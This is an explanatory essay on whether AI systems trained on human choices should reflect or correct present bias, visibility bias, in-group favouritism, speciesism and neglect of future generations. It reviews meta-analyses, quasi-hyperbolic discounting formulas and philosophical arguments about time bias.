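# Should AI systems correct or reflect human present bias and in-group favouritism?

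## What are these biases, and what does it mean to reflect or correct them?

Many AI systems learn from human choices. A video site's software learns from clicks and viewing time which clip to show next, and companies train chatbots partly on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. These choices are biased in consistent ways. People tend to favour the present over the future, the visible over the unseen and their own group over outsiders, and they often give little weight to future generations and to animals. A system that learns from these choices can learn the biases too. Its designers can then reflect a bias (reproduce it at its existing strength), amplify it (usually unintentionally) or correct it (deliberately counteract it).

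### One windfall, three assistants

Suppose a woman unexpectedly receives $2,000 and asks an AI assistant whether to spend it on a holiday or save it. She has resolved several times to save, but has spent the money each time. An assistant that reflects her bias predicts what she would do without advice, and recommends the holiday. An assistant that amplifies it recommends the holiday even when she would have chosen to save, for example because her employer had offered to double whatever she put away. An assistant that corrects it gives her later wellbeing as much weight as she does when she plans ahead, so here it would probably tell her to save.

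Current AI assistants can recommend much more patience than people usually show. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, asked 1,000 American adults to write their own requests for advice on spending, saving and investing. They put these requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and simulated people who followed its answers year after year. More than 20 per cent of the real respondents in every age group had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, while virtually all the simulated followers had passed that mark by the age of 30. The researchers suggest paternalism as one possible explanation, with the advice aiming high because people tend to fall short of the targets they receive. The simulation assumes that people follow the advice, but they usually follow financial advice much less closely.

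Models can also go to the opposite extreme. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, a small language model, chose $31 today over a guaranteed $620 in seven days, on the grounds that immediate money is useful for immediate needs. Almost anyone would wait for the $620. The example comes from the far end of a search for the model's breaking point, so it illustrates how a model can amplify present bias but doesn't show how common this is.

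### Present bias in a formula

Present bias is extra weight on what happens now over anything later, so that a person drops a plan made in advance when the moment comes. Economists usually write it like this:

U = u(now) + β × Σ δ^k × u(k periods later), summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

Here u is the wellbeing a person gets in one period and U is the total she acts on. Each further period of delay multiplies the weight of a benefit or harm by the discount factor δ (delta). At δ = 0.95 a year, a benefit keeps 95 per cent of its weight after one year and about 90 per cent after two. Present bias is measured by β (beta), which multiplies the weight of everything later than now by the same amount, however long the delay. A β of 1 means no present bias, and lower values mean stronger bias.

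To see how the plan collapses, suppose the holiday is worth 100 units of wellbeing now and the savings 120 units in a year, with β at 0.7 and δ at 0.95. Today the savings count for 0.7 × 0.95 × 120, or about 80, so the woman books the holiday. If she had known about the money a year earlier, β would have reduced both options by the same proportion, because both would have been in the future. The holiday would have counted for about 67 and the savings for about 76, so she would have planned to save. The only difference between the two decisions is how close the holiday is.

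The three assistants would use different values of β in this example. One that reflects her bias uses her own β of 0.7. One that amplifies it might use 0.4, and would recommend the holiday even if the savings were worth 170 units, when she would have chosen to save without its help. The correcting assistant sets β to 1, values the original savings at 114 units and recommends saving. It wouldn't always recommend saving, because it leaves her δ unchanged. If the savings were worth only 104 units, it would recommend the holiday.

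Setting β to 1 is an established standard for what is good for someone. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, call it "long-run utility", the person's own view of her life from a distance, and argue for it while granting that economists have no agreed criterion. An adviser can go beyond this standard by giving the future extra weight. *Artificial Finance* (2025) put such choices to seven language models, and the median β of the answers from Google's Gemini was 1.13. Choukhmane and colleagues could fit GPT-5.2's advice to a standard model only with a yearly discount factor of 1.034, which makes next year count for more than this one. A more structured prompt brought the factor down to 0.99. Choukhmane and colleagues label this factor β, but it plays the role of δ here, so it measures general patience and not present bias.

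δ alone makes people prefer sooner to later, but it can't plausibly explain noticeable impatience from one day to the next. O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of Johnny, who cares 1 per cent more about today than about tomorrow. If δ had to account for that, the daily discount factor would compound to 0.026 over 365 days, and Johnny would care roughly 40 times more about now than about a year from now, which nobody does. His impatience therefore points to a special weight on the present, which β represents.

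The formula applies to wellbeing, and money is a poor measure of it. A person can receive cash today and enjoy it next year, or borrow against a later payment, so her choice between two payment dates is weak evidence about her β unless she is short of cash. For this reason, researchers in some newer experiments ask people when they would rather do unpleasant work. Payment choices are even weaker evidence in the $31 test, because a language model has no living expenses. The problem also matters for advice, since a woman who needs the $2,000 for this month's rent is not showing present bias. GPT-5.2 allowed for this to some degree by recommending saving rates about 10 percentage points lower when a request mentioned financial hardship.

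People also differ in whether they foresee their own present bias. Economists call those who do "sophisticated" and those who don't "naïve". A sophisticated person may ask the assistant in advance to hold her to her plan. A naïve person expects each month to start saving the next, so she sees no reason to ask.

### Bias towards the seen, the near and the familiar

Visibility bias is the tendency to give more weight to benefits or harms that are vivid, identified or widely seen than to equal ones that are statistical or unseen. In the textbook example, a photograph of one named child is supposed to raise more for charity than a figure for thousands of children, though the measured effect is weaker than its fame suggests. Han, Hirshleifer and Walden (2023), in *Visibility Bias in the Transmission of Consumption Beliefs and Undersaving*, use the term more narrowly. In their mathematical model,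 people notice what others spend but not what they save. They conclude that everyone is spending heavily and that good times must lie ahead, so they spend more themselves, which gives others more spending to notice.

In-group favouritism is treating members of one's own group better than outsiders, whether the group is defined by nationality, religion, race or support for a football club. Speciesism is giving a being's interests less weight because of its species. Philosophers use the term moral weight (w) for how much a being's interests count relative to those of a present human. Someone might set a low w for a shrimp because she doubts that it feels much. Her doubt may be wrong, but her low w is speciesist only if she would keep it after learning that a shrimp suffers as intensely as she does.

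Neglect of future generations means giving little or no weight to the interests of people who will live later because of when they live. It resembles present bias and is easily confused with it, but the people who lose out are strangers rather than one's own later self. It can also occur without a low β. A δ of 0.98 a year looks mild in a pension plan, but if a government applies it to the wellbeing of people 500 years away, each of them counts for roughly 1/24,000 as much as a person today.

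### How a system learns what people want

Preference learning means training a system to predict what people will choose or approve of, and to provide it. A common form for chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the one they prefer. The developers train a second model to predict those marks, then adjust the chatbot by trial and error until the second model scores its answers highly. Video and social media sites work more directly from behaviour, estimating what each user will click or watch and moving it up the page. Neither procedure by itself includes a check on whether people's choices were wise.

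"What people want" can mean at least three things. A person's revealed preference is what her behaviour suggests she wants. The woman has always spent her spare money, so her revealed preference is to spend it. Her stated preference, which is what she says she wants when asked, is to save. Her reflective preference is what she would want after informed and unhurried thought. That might be to save, or to take the holiday if she realised that her father will not be fit to travel for much longer.

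Behaviour is plentiful and easy to record, which makes revealed preference a natural source of evidence about what people want. The philosopher Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists problems with relying on it. People choose things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or steep discounting of the future. Some want to control others' private lives or to see them fail. People who have had few opportunities may also have learned to want little, so a system that satisfies their preferences helps to keep them where they are. Many different sets of goals also fit the same behaviour, and choosing among them requires an assumption about how rational the person is. If the woman books the holiday, she may be present-biased, with a β of 0.7. She may instead have no present bias, with a β of 1, and a strong wish to see her father by the sea, in which case a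 system that corrected her would make her worse off.

Relying on what people would prefer on reflection helps with some of this. But designers can't observe those preferences, so they have to estimate them, and their estimates depend on their own idea of good reasoning. Gabriel, drawing on David Hume, adds that someone can be fully informed and reason well about means while pursuing any goal, including a cruel one. Reflection may well lead people to correct a poor savings plan, but it won't necessarily remove favouritism, which some people hold to even when they are calm.

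### Bias need not mean error

Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, follow the philosopher Thomas Kelly in defining a bias as a "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". This is wider than the everyday sense, in which a bias is a mistake. A biased coin, for example, departs from the symmetry between heads and tails without being wrong about anything. They prefer Kelly's definition to the looser idea of bias as any deviation from a standard, because that would make every crime a bias.

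The definition fits all the biases above. Ordinary discounting is symmetric in time because shifting two outcomes by the same amount doesn't change which one a person prefers. A β below 1 breaks that symmetry only at the present moment. Visibility bias breaks a symmetry between equal harms, and the remaining three break symmetries between beings. Calling them biases in this sense leaves open whether they are faults. For example, a father who feeds his own children first is biased by this definition, but few people would want to correct him. Preferences are also asymmetries, as Waters and Honenberger point out, and a system without any would have no basis for recommending anything.

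Waters and Honenberger give three grounds on which a bias can be unacceptable: it makes a system represent something inaccurately, it leads to an unfair allocation between individuals or groups, or it departs from a valid ideal of reasoning. A reflected bias can be accurate and still be unacceptable on one of the other grounds. Suppose a model learns from donors' past gifts exactly how much less they give to foreigners, and then distributes a relief fund in the same proportions. The model represents the donors accurately. Someone who objects has to argue that the allocation is unfair, and more data on donors will not settle that.

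### Who bears the cost

Present bias mainly harms the person who has it, as does visibility bias when it distorts her own budget. In-group favouritism, speciesism and neglect of future generations harm others. Visibility bias does too when it steers aid or public money away from people nobody sees. But present bias can also harm other people. The money a parent fails to save would have helped her children too, and a town council that puts off flood defences every year may leave the bill to residents who have not yet moved in.

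The division matters because of paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choice for her own good without her consent. An assistant that overrode the woman's decision to travel could be accused of paternalism, but one that declined to help her cheat a neighbour could not, because it would be protecting the neighbour. Gabriel cites John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which holds that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, draws a similar line. Claude may voice concern about a legal but dangerous activity, and should respect that the decision belongs to the user. Where third parties could be harmed, the document compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect others. It also includes animal welfare among the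 values to weigh.

A correction that isn't paternalistic can still be illegitimate, because someone has to decide which outsiders count and for how much. Developers have reason to be wary of making that decision. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a commentary on its rules for model behaviour, warns against training models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society. It argues that this would put OpenAI in the position of deciding moral questions very broadly.

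### Advisers, feeds and allocators

What correction involves also depends on the system's job. An adviser, such as a chatbot asked about a windfall, can correct openly by showing what the money would be worth in ten years. The choice stays with the user, who can argue with the answer or ignore it.

A ranking feed selects what people see before they ask for anything. Users cannot consider items they are never shown, and they seldom know why they were shown the others. Present bias and visibility bias can work together here, because a click is an immediate choice and the most vivid item is most likely to get it. Anthropic cites media optimised for engagement as technology that can serve people's short-term interests to their long-term detriment. Holiday pictures probably attract more clicks than savings accounts do. If so, a feed that ranks by clicks also contributes to the spiral that Han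 and colleagues describe.

Some AI systems allocate resources among people, or between people and other beings. They may rank patients for transplants or divide a relief budget among several countries. Their designers may train them on officials' past decisions or on public surveys, and those who lose out may have supplied none of the data. A patient whom the software ranks low cannot ignore the ranking the way a user can ignore a chatbot's advice. Nearly all the harm from a bias in such a system falls on people other than those from whom the system learned it.

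## How strong are these biases in people?

On average, people show both present bias and in-group favouritism, but the strength depends a good deal on what researchers measure. The strongest evidence is for in-group favouritism in experimental games and for present bias about things other than money, such as food or tedious work. Present bias for money is small, and economists disagree about its cause. The evidence on how people feel about future generations is newer and more limited. Researchers failed to replicate the best-known demonstration of visibility bias.

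The best estimates come from meta-analyses, which average the results of comparable studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. These averages can still mislead, because studies with unwelcome results may never be published.

### Measuring present bias with tokens

Economists often measure β with the convex time budget, a task that Andreoni and Sprenger introduced in 2012. Each participant divides 100 tokens between an earlier payment date and a later one, when each token is worth more. Suppose a token is worth 20 cents today or 25 cents in five weeks. Someone who puts 40 tokens on today and 60 on the later date gets $8 now and $15 in five weeks.

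Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, found that researchers ask about 22 such questions on average, varying the dates and the exchange rate. To isolate present bias, researchers compare two pairs of dates that are equally far apart and pay the same interest. One pair starts today and the other starts in the future. A person who moves tokens to the earlier date only when that date is today shows present bias.

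In the simplest version of the model, a person's preferred split satisfies this equation:

earlier payment ÷ later payment = (β × δ^k × (1 + r))^(1/(α − 1))

Here r is the interest for waiting k days, and α, which is below 1, describes how quickly the value of extra money to a person diminishes. β matters only when the earlier date is today. Suppose someone has an α of 0.5 and a δ so close to 1 that it has little effect over five weeks. At the exchange rate above, she puts about 44 tokens on the earlier date when both dates are in the future. If her β is 0.9, she puts about 50 there when the earlier date is today. Researchers estimate β from shifts like this.

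People might also favour today's money because they doubt that the experimenter will pay later, or because collecting a second payment is a nuisance. Andreoni and Sprenger therefore gave participants a researcher's business card so they could get in touch if the money didn't arrive. They also split the participation fee between the two dates, so that everyone would receive a payment on both.

### The pooled estimates of β

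Imai and colleagues collected 220 estimates of β from 28 articles that used this task. They estimated an overall average of 0.95, where 1 means no present bias. For money alone the average was 0.98, which they couldn't distinguish statistically from 1. When participants divided up tedious work instead of money, it was 0.88.

Imai and colleagues also looked for selective reporting, which happens when researchers or journals hold back results that contradict expectations. A small, imprecise study's estimate can fall well above or below the true value by chance. If only the low values of β are published, imprecise studies will seem to show more present bias than precise ones. The researchers found a modest pattern like this, and it looked stronger in the experiments on work. After correcting for it in several ways, they settled on values of β close to 1 for money and 0.90 to 0.93 for work. But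 one method gave 0.99 for work, where they had only 24 estimates from nine studies.

*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) drew on 86 studies and found stronger present bias, especially for rewards other than money. An earlier version, *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2021), covered 62 papers, many of which used methods other than the token task. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

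| Meta-analysis | β for money | β for other rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Imai and colleagues, 2019 | close to 1 | 0.90 to 0.93 (work only) |
| Cheung and colleagues, 2021 | 0.87 (0.82 to 0.92) | 0.66 (0.51 to 0.85), uncorrected |
| Cheung and colleagues, 2025 | 0.938 (0.905 to 0.972) | 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857) |

On the 2025 figures, people value a payment about 6 per cent less simply because it isn't immediate, and they value non-monetary rewards about a quarter less. They show more present bias over tedious work than over money, but less than over non-monetary rewards. Cheung and colleagues found no sign of selective reporting in the studies of non-monetary rewards, and the money figures are already adjusted for it.

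The difference between the two averages is large enough to change decisions. The woman with the $2,000 windfall was choosing between a holiday worth 100 units now and savings worth 114 after ordinary discounting. She saves only if her β is above 0.877. The interval for money is entirely above that value, and the interval for other rewards is entirely below it. The lower average is probably the better guide here, because a holiday is something she consumes. But these intervals are for averages, and any one person's β can be well outside them.

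Cheung and colleagues' two sets of figures also show that the estimates have moved towards 1, the value that means no present bias. In the 2021 version they had already noticed this drift in the estimates for money. Several careful experiments that accounted for trust and the trouble of collecting payments had found no present bias for money. Of the 68 estimates for money in that version, 57 per cent showed present bias, 36 per cent showed none and 7 per cent showed the reverse, with people more patient about today than about the future. Present bias was stronger among adults in general than among university students, so experiments on students may understate it.

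### Why the figures could be too low or too high

Present bias may be strongest when "now" means within minutes. In the token experiments with money, Imai and colleagues found stronger present bias when participants got the "immediate" payment by the end of the session than when it arrived later that day. They also cite research by the economist Ned Augenblick in which a delay of a few hours substantially reduced present bias for tedious work. An experimenter who pays "today" by bank transfer may therefore miss much of the effect.

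Uncertainty may also hide some present bias. In many experiments, participants make a long series of choices knowing that only one, picked at random, will count. Reddinger (2025), in a job market paper, had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks. He compared choices they made two days ahead with choices they made when the work was imminent, and found far greater present bias when the choice was certain to take effect. This single experiment gives some reason to suspect that the pooled figure for work understates present bias.

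Other economists think that answers in the money experiments reflect mistakes rather than present bias. *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2025) examines the familiar finding that people are very impatient over short delays and much less so over long ones. This pattern was strongest among people who chose inconsistently or felt unsure of their answers, and it grew when the researchers made the choices more complicated. It also appeared almost unchanged in tasks that required similar calculations but involved no delay. Enke and colleagues conclude that people who discount the future at a constant rate could give the same answers by mistake.

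This is a serious objection to reading much into choices between sums of money. It has less force against experiments in which people put off work they had agreed to do. *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards*, an experiment with 697 low-income Chinese high school students, also makes it hard to dismiss the money results completely. The students showed strong present bias for both money and food, and those with more bias for one tended to have more for the other. The measures predicted their drinking and their performance at school. Trouble with arithmetic could explain poor marks, but it less obviously explains drinking.

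### Favouring a group that means nothing

The social psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues showed that people favour their own group even when only a label defines it. Fischer and Derham (2016), in *Is in-group bias culture-dependent?*, list the conditions of these "minimal group" experiments. Participants never meet, and nobody knows who belongs to which group. The basis for the grouping, such as a preference for one painter over another, is unrelated to the task. Participants' decisions affect the groups but don't directly benefit the person deciding.

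Tajfel's participants divided points among people known to them only by code number and group. Some tried to maximise the total for everyone, while others tried to maximise their own group's total or its lead over the other group.

Fischer and Derham pooled 269 samples with 21,266 people from 18 societies, covering both minimal and real groups. On average, people favoured their in-group in all 18 societies, although the intervals for five included zero. Those five had only one to three samples each, while Britain and the United States together supplied more than half of the total. The averages also combine how people rate a group with how they share out points or money, so they are a poor measure of how much an outsider loses from favouritism.

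Games with real payoffs provide clearer evidence. Dorrough, Glöckner and colleagues (2015), in *The development of ingroup favoritism in repeated social dilemmas*, used a typical one. Two players each get 10 tokens and decide how many to send to the other, and the experimenters double whatever they send. If both send everything, both finish with 20. But a player earns the most by keeping everything while the other sends everything, so the number of tokens sent measures cooperation.

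Balliet and colleagues combined 212 studies of cooperation in such dilemmas. Dorrough and colleagues report that people in these studies cooperated more with their own group by 0.32 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. If the choices follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen decision about an insider would be more cooperative than one about an outsider about 59 per cent of the time. Because so many studies support it, this is among the firmest findings on any of these biases.

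### Favouritism across 20 countries

Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, found a much larger effect. They assigned 1,850 people to groups by their answers in a colour identification task, and had each compete against a member of the other group for a bonus. Each person then made 58 choices between a selfish option and a prosocial one, which lowered the chooser's payoff slightly but raised the other player's by more.

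The odds of a prosocial choice were 4.57 times as high when the other player belonged to the same group (95 per cent interval 3.44 to 6.11). At that ratio, someone who acts prosocially towards outsiders 20 per cent of the time would do so towards insiders about 53 per cent of the time. The effect appeared in every country or regional group that Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup analysed, though its size varied widely.

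Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup measured how much each participant generally cared about other people's payoffs, and those who cared more favoured insiders over outsiders by a larger margin. This may be because selfish people give little to anyone, so they have little to withhold from outsiders. The pattern held in most of the countries studied but reversed in some.

This effect is much bigger than the one in Balliet's meta-analysis, probably partly because competing for a bonus strengthened the sense of two sides, which makes the groups less than minimal. Each participant also faced members of both groups many times, with the other player's group shown on the screen. The odds ratio is therefore a good measure of what people do when an experimenter draws their attention to group membership, but a poor guide to how much they discriminate in ordinary life.

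The researchers also tracked participants' eye movements through their webcams. People took about 4 per cent longer over decisions about insiders and looked at slightly more of the information on the screen. These differences were small and changed direction in some countries. The other player's group made no overall difference to how participants divided their attention between the two players' payoffs. The choices are much stronger evidence of favouritism than the eye movements.

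Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup expected more in-group favouritism in collectivist societies, where people depend more on close social ties, but found more in individualist ones. Countries with less effective governments showed more favouritism, as predicted. Both patterns are suggestive at best, because only 20 countries were compared.

### When favouritism doesn't appear

Espín, Espinosa and colleagues found no in-group favouritism on average in *Conflicting identities and cooperation between groups* (2025). The 194 participants, in 14 centres of a Spanish mentoring programme for young adults at risk of social exclusion, played a cooperation game with someone from their own centre and with someone from another. On a scale from −1 to 1, where positive numbers mean favouring one's own centre, the average was 0.005, with a standard error of 0.045. About 68 per cent treated the two partners alike,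 and the rest divided evenly between favouring their own centre and favouring the other.

The average combines two groups with opposite tendencies. Of the participants, 112 had grown up under legal guardianship, often in foster homes, and faced a social stigma for it, while the other 82 had not. Among those new to their centre, participants with the stigma tended to favour outsiders, and those without it tended to favour their own centre. Both tendencies weakened or reversed with time in the programme. Both groups favoured their own centre less the more likely a partner there was to come from the stigmatised group.

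One modest study of an unusual population can't outweigh 212 others, but it is evidence against the idea that people always prefer their own group. People in a low-status group may share society's poor opinion of it. The centres were also administrative groupings, and participants may have cared less about them than about whether someone had grown up in care.

Dorrough and colleagues found that comparison between groups can matter too. In their experiments, students in two German cities played with ten people from their own university and ten from the other, some starting with their own group and some with the other. They showed no favouritism in the first round. It emerged clearly only after they switched groups, even though they had known from the start which group they were playing with. Over all the rounds, students sent their own group about 0.7 more tokens out of 10 in the first experiment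 and about 1.0 more in the second.

### Expecting a favour in return

In-group favouritism can come from caring more about insiders or from expecting more of them. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* (Everett, Faber and Crockett, 2015) calls the first a matter of preferences and the second a matter of beliefs. On the first account, a person's group is part of her identity, so its success feels like her own. On the second, which the social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi developed, people are generous to insiders because they expect generosity from the group in general, though not necessarily from the person they help.

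Yamagishi's account shows that Tajfel's design didn't rule out self-interest as a motive. Participants couldn't award points to themselves, but they knew they would receive the points that others gave them. Someone who expected members of their group to favour each other therefore had a reason to do the same.

The two accounts make different predictions about how a player will treat an insider who doesn't know which group the player belongs to. She should still favour that partner if she simply cares more about insiders, but she has no reason to if her favouritism depends on expecting help as a fellow member, because the partner can't recognise her as one. In Yamagishi's experiments, favouritism largely disappeared when only one side knew about the shared membership. Balliet and colleagues also found in their meta-analysis that favouritism depended partly on whether both players knew each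 other's group. People's expectations of insiders and outsiders differed by 0.41 standard deviations, slightly more than their cooperation did.

But expected reciprocity probably doesn't explain all of the favouritism. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup found strong favouritism in a version of the dictator game, in which one person decides and the other must accept the result. Everett and colleagues note that this game in principle leaves no role for expecting a return. Yamagishi's defenders can reply that people carry a habit of reciprocity into games where it no longer benefits them. Dorrough and colleagues' results also fit poorly with a simple version of the belief account, because the change of partners drove favouritism more than any gradual change in what people expected. The evidence supports reciprocity as a large part of the explanation, but doesn't show how large.

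### Named victims and visible spending

Researchers usually test for visibility bias in charity by measuring the identifiable victim effect. They ask some people to give to one named person and others to give to a cause described in statistics, then compare the donations. In the classic experiment, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic found that people gave more to a named child. Lee and Feeley later pooled the studies of the effect and found only a small average difference. Maier and colleagues repeated the classic experiment and didn't find the effect.

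The claim that people generally give more to an identified victim is therefore weakly supported. A vivid appeal may still increase donations in some circumstances, but the size of the effect in the original experiment can't be used to predict how donors will usually behave.

Han and colleagues explain undersaving with a mathematical model in which people see what others spend but not what they save. The model doesn't give a pooled measure of the bias comparable to β.

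### Future people

Coleman and DeSteno (2024), in *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, ran four experiments with 4,698 participants to test whether people feel less empathy for someone who will suffer later. In the first, 399 people read about Mary, who breaks her ankle while jogging. Half read that this happened in 2022 and half that it would happen in 2047. The 2047 group felt 0.23 standard deviations less distress. In a second experiment, 672 people read about breathing trouble instead of a broken ankle, and the difference was 0.28 standard deviations.

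Participants didn't seem to think that the future Mary would hurt much less. In both experiments, their estimates of her pain did not differ to a statistically significant degree between the two dates. Coleman and DeSteno conclude that people recognise that the pain is the same but care less about it when it is in the future. Both times, the estimates were slightly lower for the future date, by about 0.14 standard deviations, so a small difference in expected pain remains possible. A follow-up that asked only about the pain again found no difference.

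Coleman and DeSteno also asked the second group of participants whether they would rather treat three people with a respiratory disease now or 300 in 50 years. On a scale from 1 (definitely the three) to 7 (definitely the 300), the average answer was 3.2, slightly favouring the three. Someone who prefers the three purely because of the delay must give each future patient less than a hundredth of the weight of a present one, equivalent to a δ below about 0.91 a year. But participants could have had other reasons, such as doubting that the promised treatment would reach anyone or expecting medicine to have improved by then, so their answers don't isolate how much date of birth mattered to them.

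The same experiments suggest that visibility plays a part. People who read about Mary in the future agreed more strongly that future lives matter equally, averaging 4.33 out of 7 against 3.81 for those who read about her in the present. They were also more willing to help the 300. In a later experiment, prompting people to imagine future suffering more vividly narrowed the empathy gap. In another, lower empathy reduced donations to a charity focused on the future compared with a similar one focused on the present.

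The drop in empathy is small, but it appeared in all four experiments, which makes it more credible than a single result. But the evidence comes from one pair of researchers, and the two Mary experiments used short invented stories and participants from an online panel. Other researchers would need to replicate the findings with real sacrifices to show how strongly people neglect future generations.

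### Animals

Speciesism is harder to quantify. Caviola, Everett and Faber measure it with a questionnaire about how people rank the interests of humans and animals. They found that high scorers also tend to show more prejudice of other kinds, such as racism and sexism. This supports treating speciesism as a lasting attitude that differs between people.

A questionnaire score can't be converted into a moral weight. Two people might agree equally strongly that humans matter more, even though one would sacrifice ten pigs to save a person and the other would sacrifice a million. Their answers may also reflect different beliefs about what pigs feel. To measure the bias itself, researchers have to get respondents to make the same assumption about how much the animal can suffer, which is difficult when people disagree about it.

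## Which of these biases are mistakes, and which are values?

Experiments can measure how strong a bias is, but not whether people are wrong to have it. Philosophers' arguments support different verdicts on different biases. Present bias looks most like a mistake, because people who have it often reject it themselves. Love for family and friends is a value on almost any view, while favouritism towards people who share only a group label with us is hard to defend. Philosophers still disagree about how much animals and future people should count, but the case for giving them no weight is weak.

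### Separating time from risk and wealth

People can have good reasons to prefer a benefit now to the same benefit later. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, gives the example of a voucher for dinner in a year. By then the restaurant may have closed or the diner's tastes changed, so it is rational to value the voucher less than dinner tonight. Philosophers disagree about the narrower case of pure time preference, which is caring less about a benefit or harm only because it comes later.

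Growing wealth is another reason to discount later payments, since an extra $100 does less for a rich person than for a poor one. Economists combine it with pure time preference in a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician:

yearly discount rate for money = ρ + η × g

Here ρ (rho) is the rate of pure time preference, and a ρ of zero is the same as a δ of 1. The growth rate of consumption is g, and η (eta) is the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when a person's consumption rises by 1 per cent. Economists who allow for the risk of human extinction usually add a small amount to ρ.

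Suppose g is 2 per cent and η is 1.5. With no pure time preference (ρ = 0), the discount rate is 3 per cent, so it is worth spending up to about $52 today to prevent $1,000 of flood damage in 100 years. If ρ is 2 per cent, the figure drops below $8. The victims' expected wealth explains the reduction from $1,000 to $52, but the further reduction to about $8 depends only on when they live.

Ramsey thought pure time preference was unjustified and blamed it on "weakness of the imagination", as Greene (2024) recounts in *Social bias, not time bias*.

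### Is it irrational to care less about one's later self?

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that "a smaller present good is not to be preferred to a greater future good". He was attacking what philosophers now call near bias, a preference for having good things soon and bad things late. Near bias is broader than present bias because it also includes a steady discount for each year of delay.

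*'Pure' Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* distinguishes three positions, which can be expressed with β and δ. Time neutralists think both should be 1. The "social scientist" accepts a constant δbelow 1 but not a β below 1, because only the latter makes people abandon their plans. Permissivists accept both.

Meghan Sullivan has developed the best-known recent argument for neutrality. It starts from the premise that a rational person's preferences don't respond to arbitrary differences, meaning differences that give no reason to prefer one thing to another. She argues that whether a pleasure comes sooner or later is an arbitrary difference, so a rational person doesn't prefer a pleasure merely because it comes sooner.

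Podgorski tests the premise on Garfield, who hates being in pain on Mondays. He would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than with it on a Monday, although pain feels the same to him on both days. Most people would call this irrational, and Sullivan's premise explains why. But David Hume thought reason can't condemn a basic preference unless that preference rests on a false belief. Others think getting what one wants is good in itself, in which case Garfield's dislike of Monday pain gives him a reason to avoid it.

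Either view would protect near bias from Sullivan's argument, but it would also protect Garfield's preference. The dispute therefore depends on whether we are more confident that Garfield is making a mistake or that basic preferences need no justification. Derek Parfit, who invented a similar case, concluded that the theories must be wrong.

### A trader who pays twice

Another argument against β below 1 could persuade even a follower of Hume, because it relies on a conflict among a person's own choices. Suppose a woman is due six units of pleasure on Tuesday and someone offers her ten on Wednesday instead. On Monday she counts pleasure a day away at half its value and pleasure two days away at a third. The six units are then worth 3 to her and the ten are worth 3.3, so she pays a small fee to switch. On Tuesday the six units are immediate and worth 6, while the ten are a day away and worth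 5. She pays another fee to switch back, so she has paid two fees for the six units she was already due.

Her δ is about 0.67 a day and her β is 0.75. With a β of 1, she would never switch back.

Podgorski, the source of these discounts, also raises several objections. The trap works only if the person trading discounts in the same way on both days, and she might become more patient on Tuesday. She also never controls both trades at once, so it is hard to say which choice was irrational. People's preferences change in other ways without anyone calling them irrational, as when a new parent starts to care less about work. The argument therefore falls short of a proof. Still, by both her Monday and Tuesday standards, she would have been better off keeping the money she paid in fees, so she has grounds to regret her present bias.

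*Against a Normative Asymmetry between Near- and Future-bias* reports general agreement that hyperbolic discounting, which is steep at first and then flattens out, is irrational, but much less agreement about near bias itself.

### Defences of near bias

The leading defence appeals to the psychological links between a person's present and later selves, such as memories, intentions and shared values. Parfit and Jeff McMahan argued that it can be rational to care less about a later self when these links are weaker. McMahan imagines a 20-year-old with a disease that will kill him within five years. A cure would give him about 60 more good years but erase his memories and transform his character. McMahan expects most people to doubt that taking it would be rational.

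Podgorski expects most people would take the cure. He adds that someone might refuse it for a different reason, because she cares about projects and people it would make her forget. Refusing for that reason doesn't imply that her later pleasures matter less.

Podgorski offers a case to separate the two explanations. Jekyll needs a painful operation and must also take a pill that will change his personality and block his memories for a day. The operation will last one hour if he has it before taking the pill, but two hours if he has it while the pill is affecting him. If weak links made later suffering matter less, Jekyll would have a reason to choose the two-hour operation. Podgorski thinks Jekyll should clearly choose the one-hour operation.

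Dale Dorsey compares near bias to friendship. If people may favour those close to them, perhaps they may also favour the later selves closest to them. Podgorski replies that the usual grounds for favouring a friend don't carry over. A woman hasn't shared more experiences with herself next week than with herself in 20 years, and she owes neither of them gratitude.

Even if one of these defences succeeds, it supports only a gradual decline in concern over the years. A woman is almost as closely linked to herself tomorrow as she is today, yet a β of 0.7 cuts the value of tomorrow's pleasures by 30 per cent. The defences therefore support a δ below 1 much more than a β below 1.

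### How near bias affects what people owe to strangers

Near bias may change a person's duties to others, even though it seems to be a private matter. *Time Bias and Altruism* (Sung, 2023) starts from the common view that people may favour themselves over strangers, but only up to a point. Suppose a 35-year-old woman may count her own wellbeing five times as heavily as a stranger's, and she discounts her future wellbeing by 5% a year (δ = 0.95). Her wellbeing at 67 then counts for less than a fifth of her wellbeing today, so by her own standards, a comfort for herself at that age matters less than an equal benefit to a stranger now.

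Sung thinks this describes much charitable giving. Financially secure people who donate usually keep going to the cinema and put less into savings, so the cost falls on their later selves. If they already discount those selves, they have less reason not to donate.

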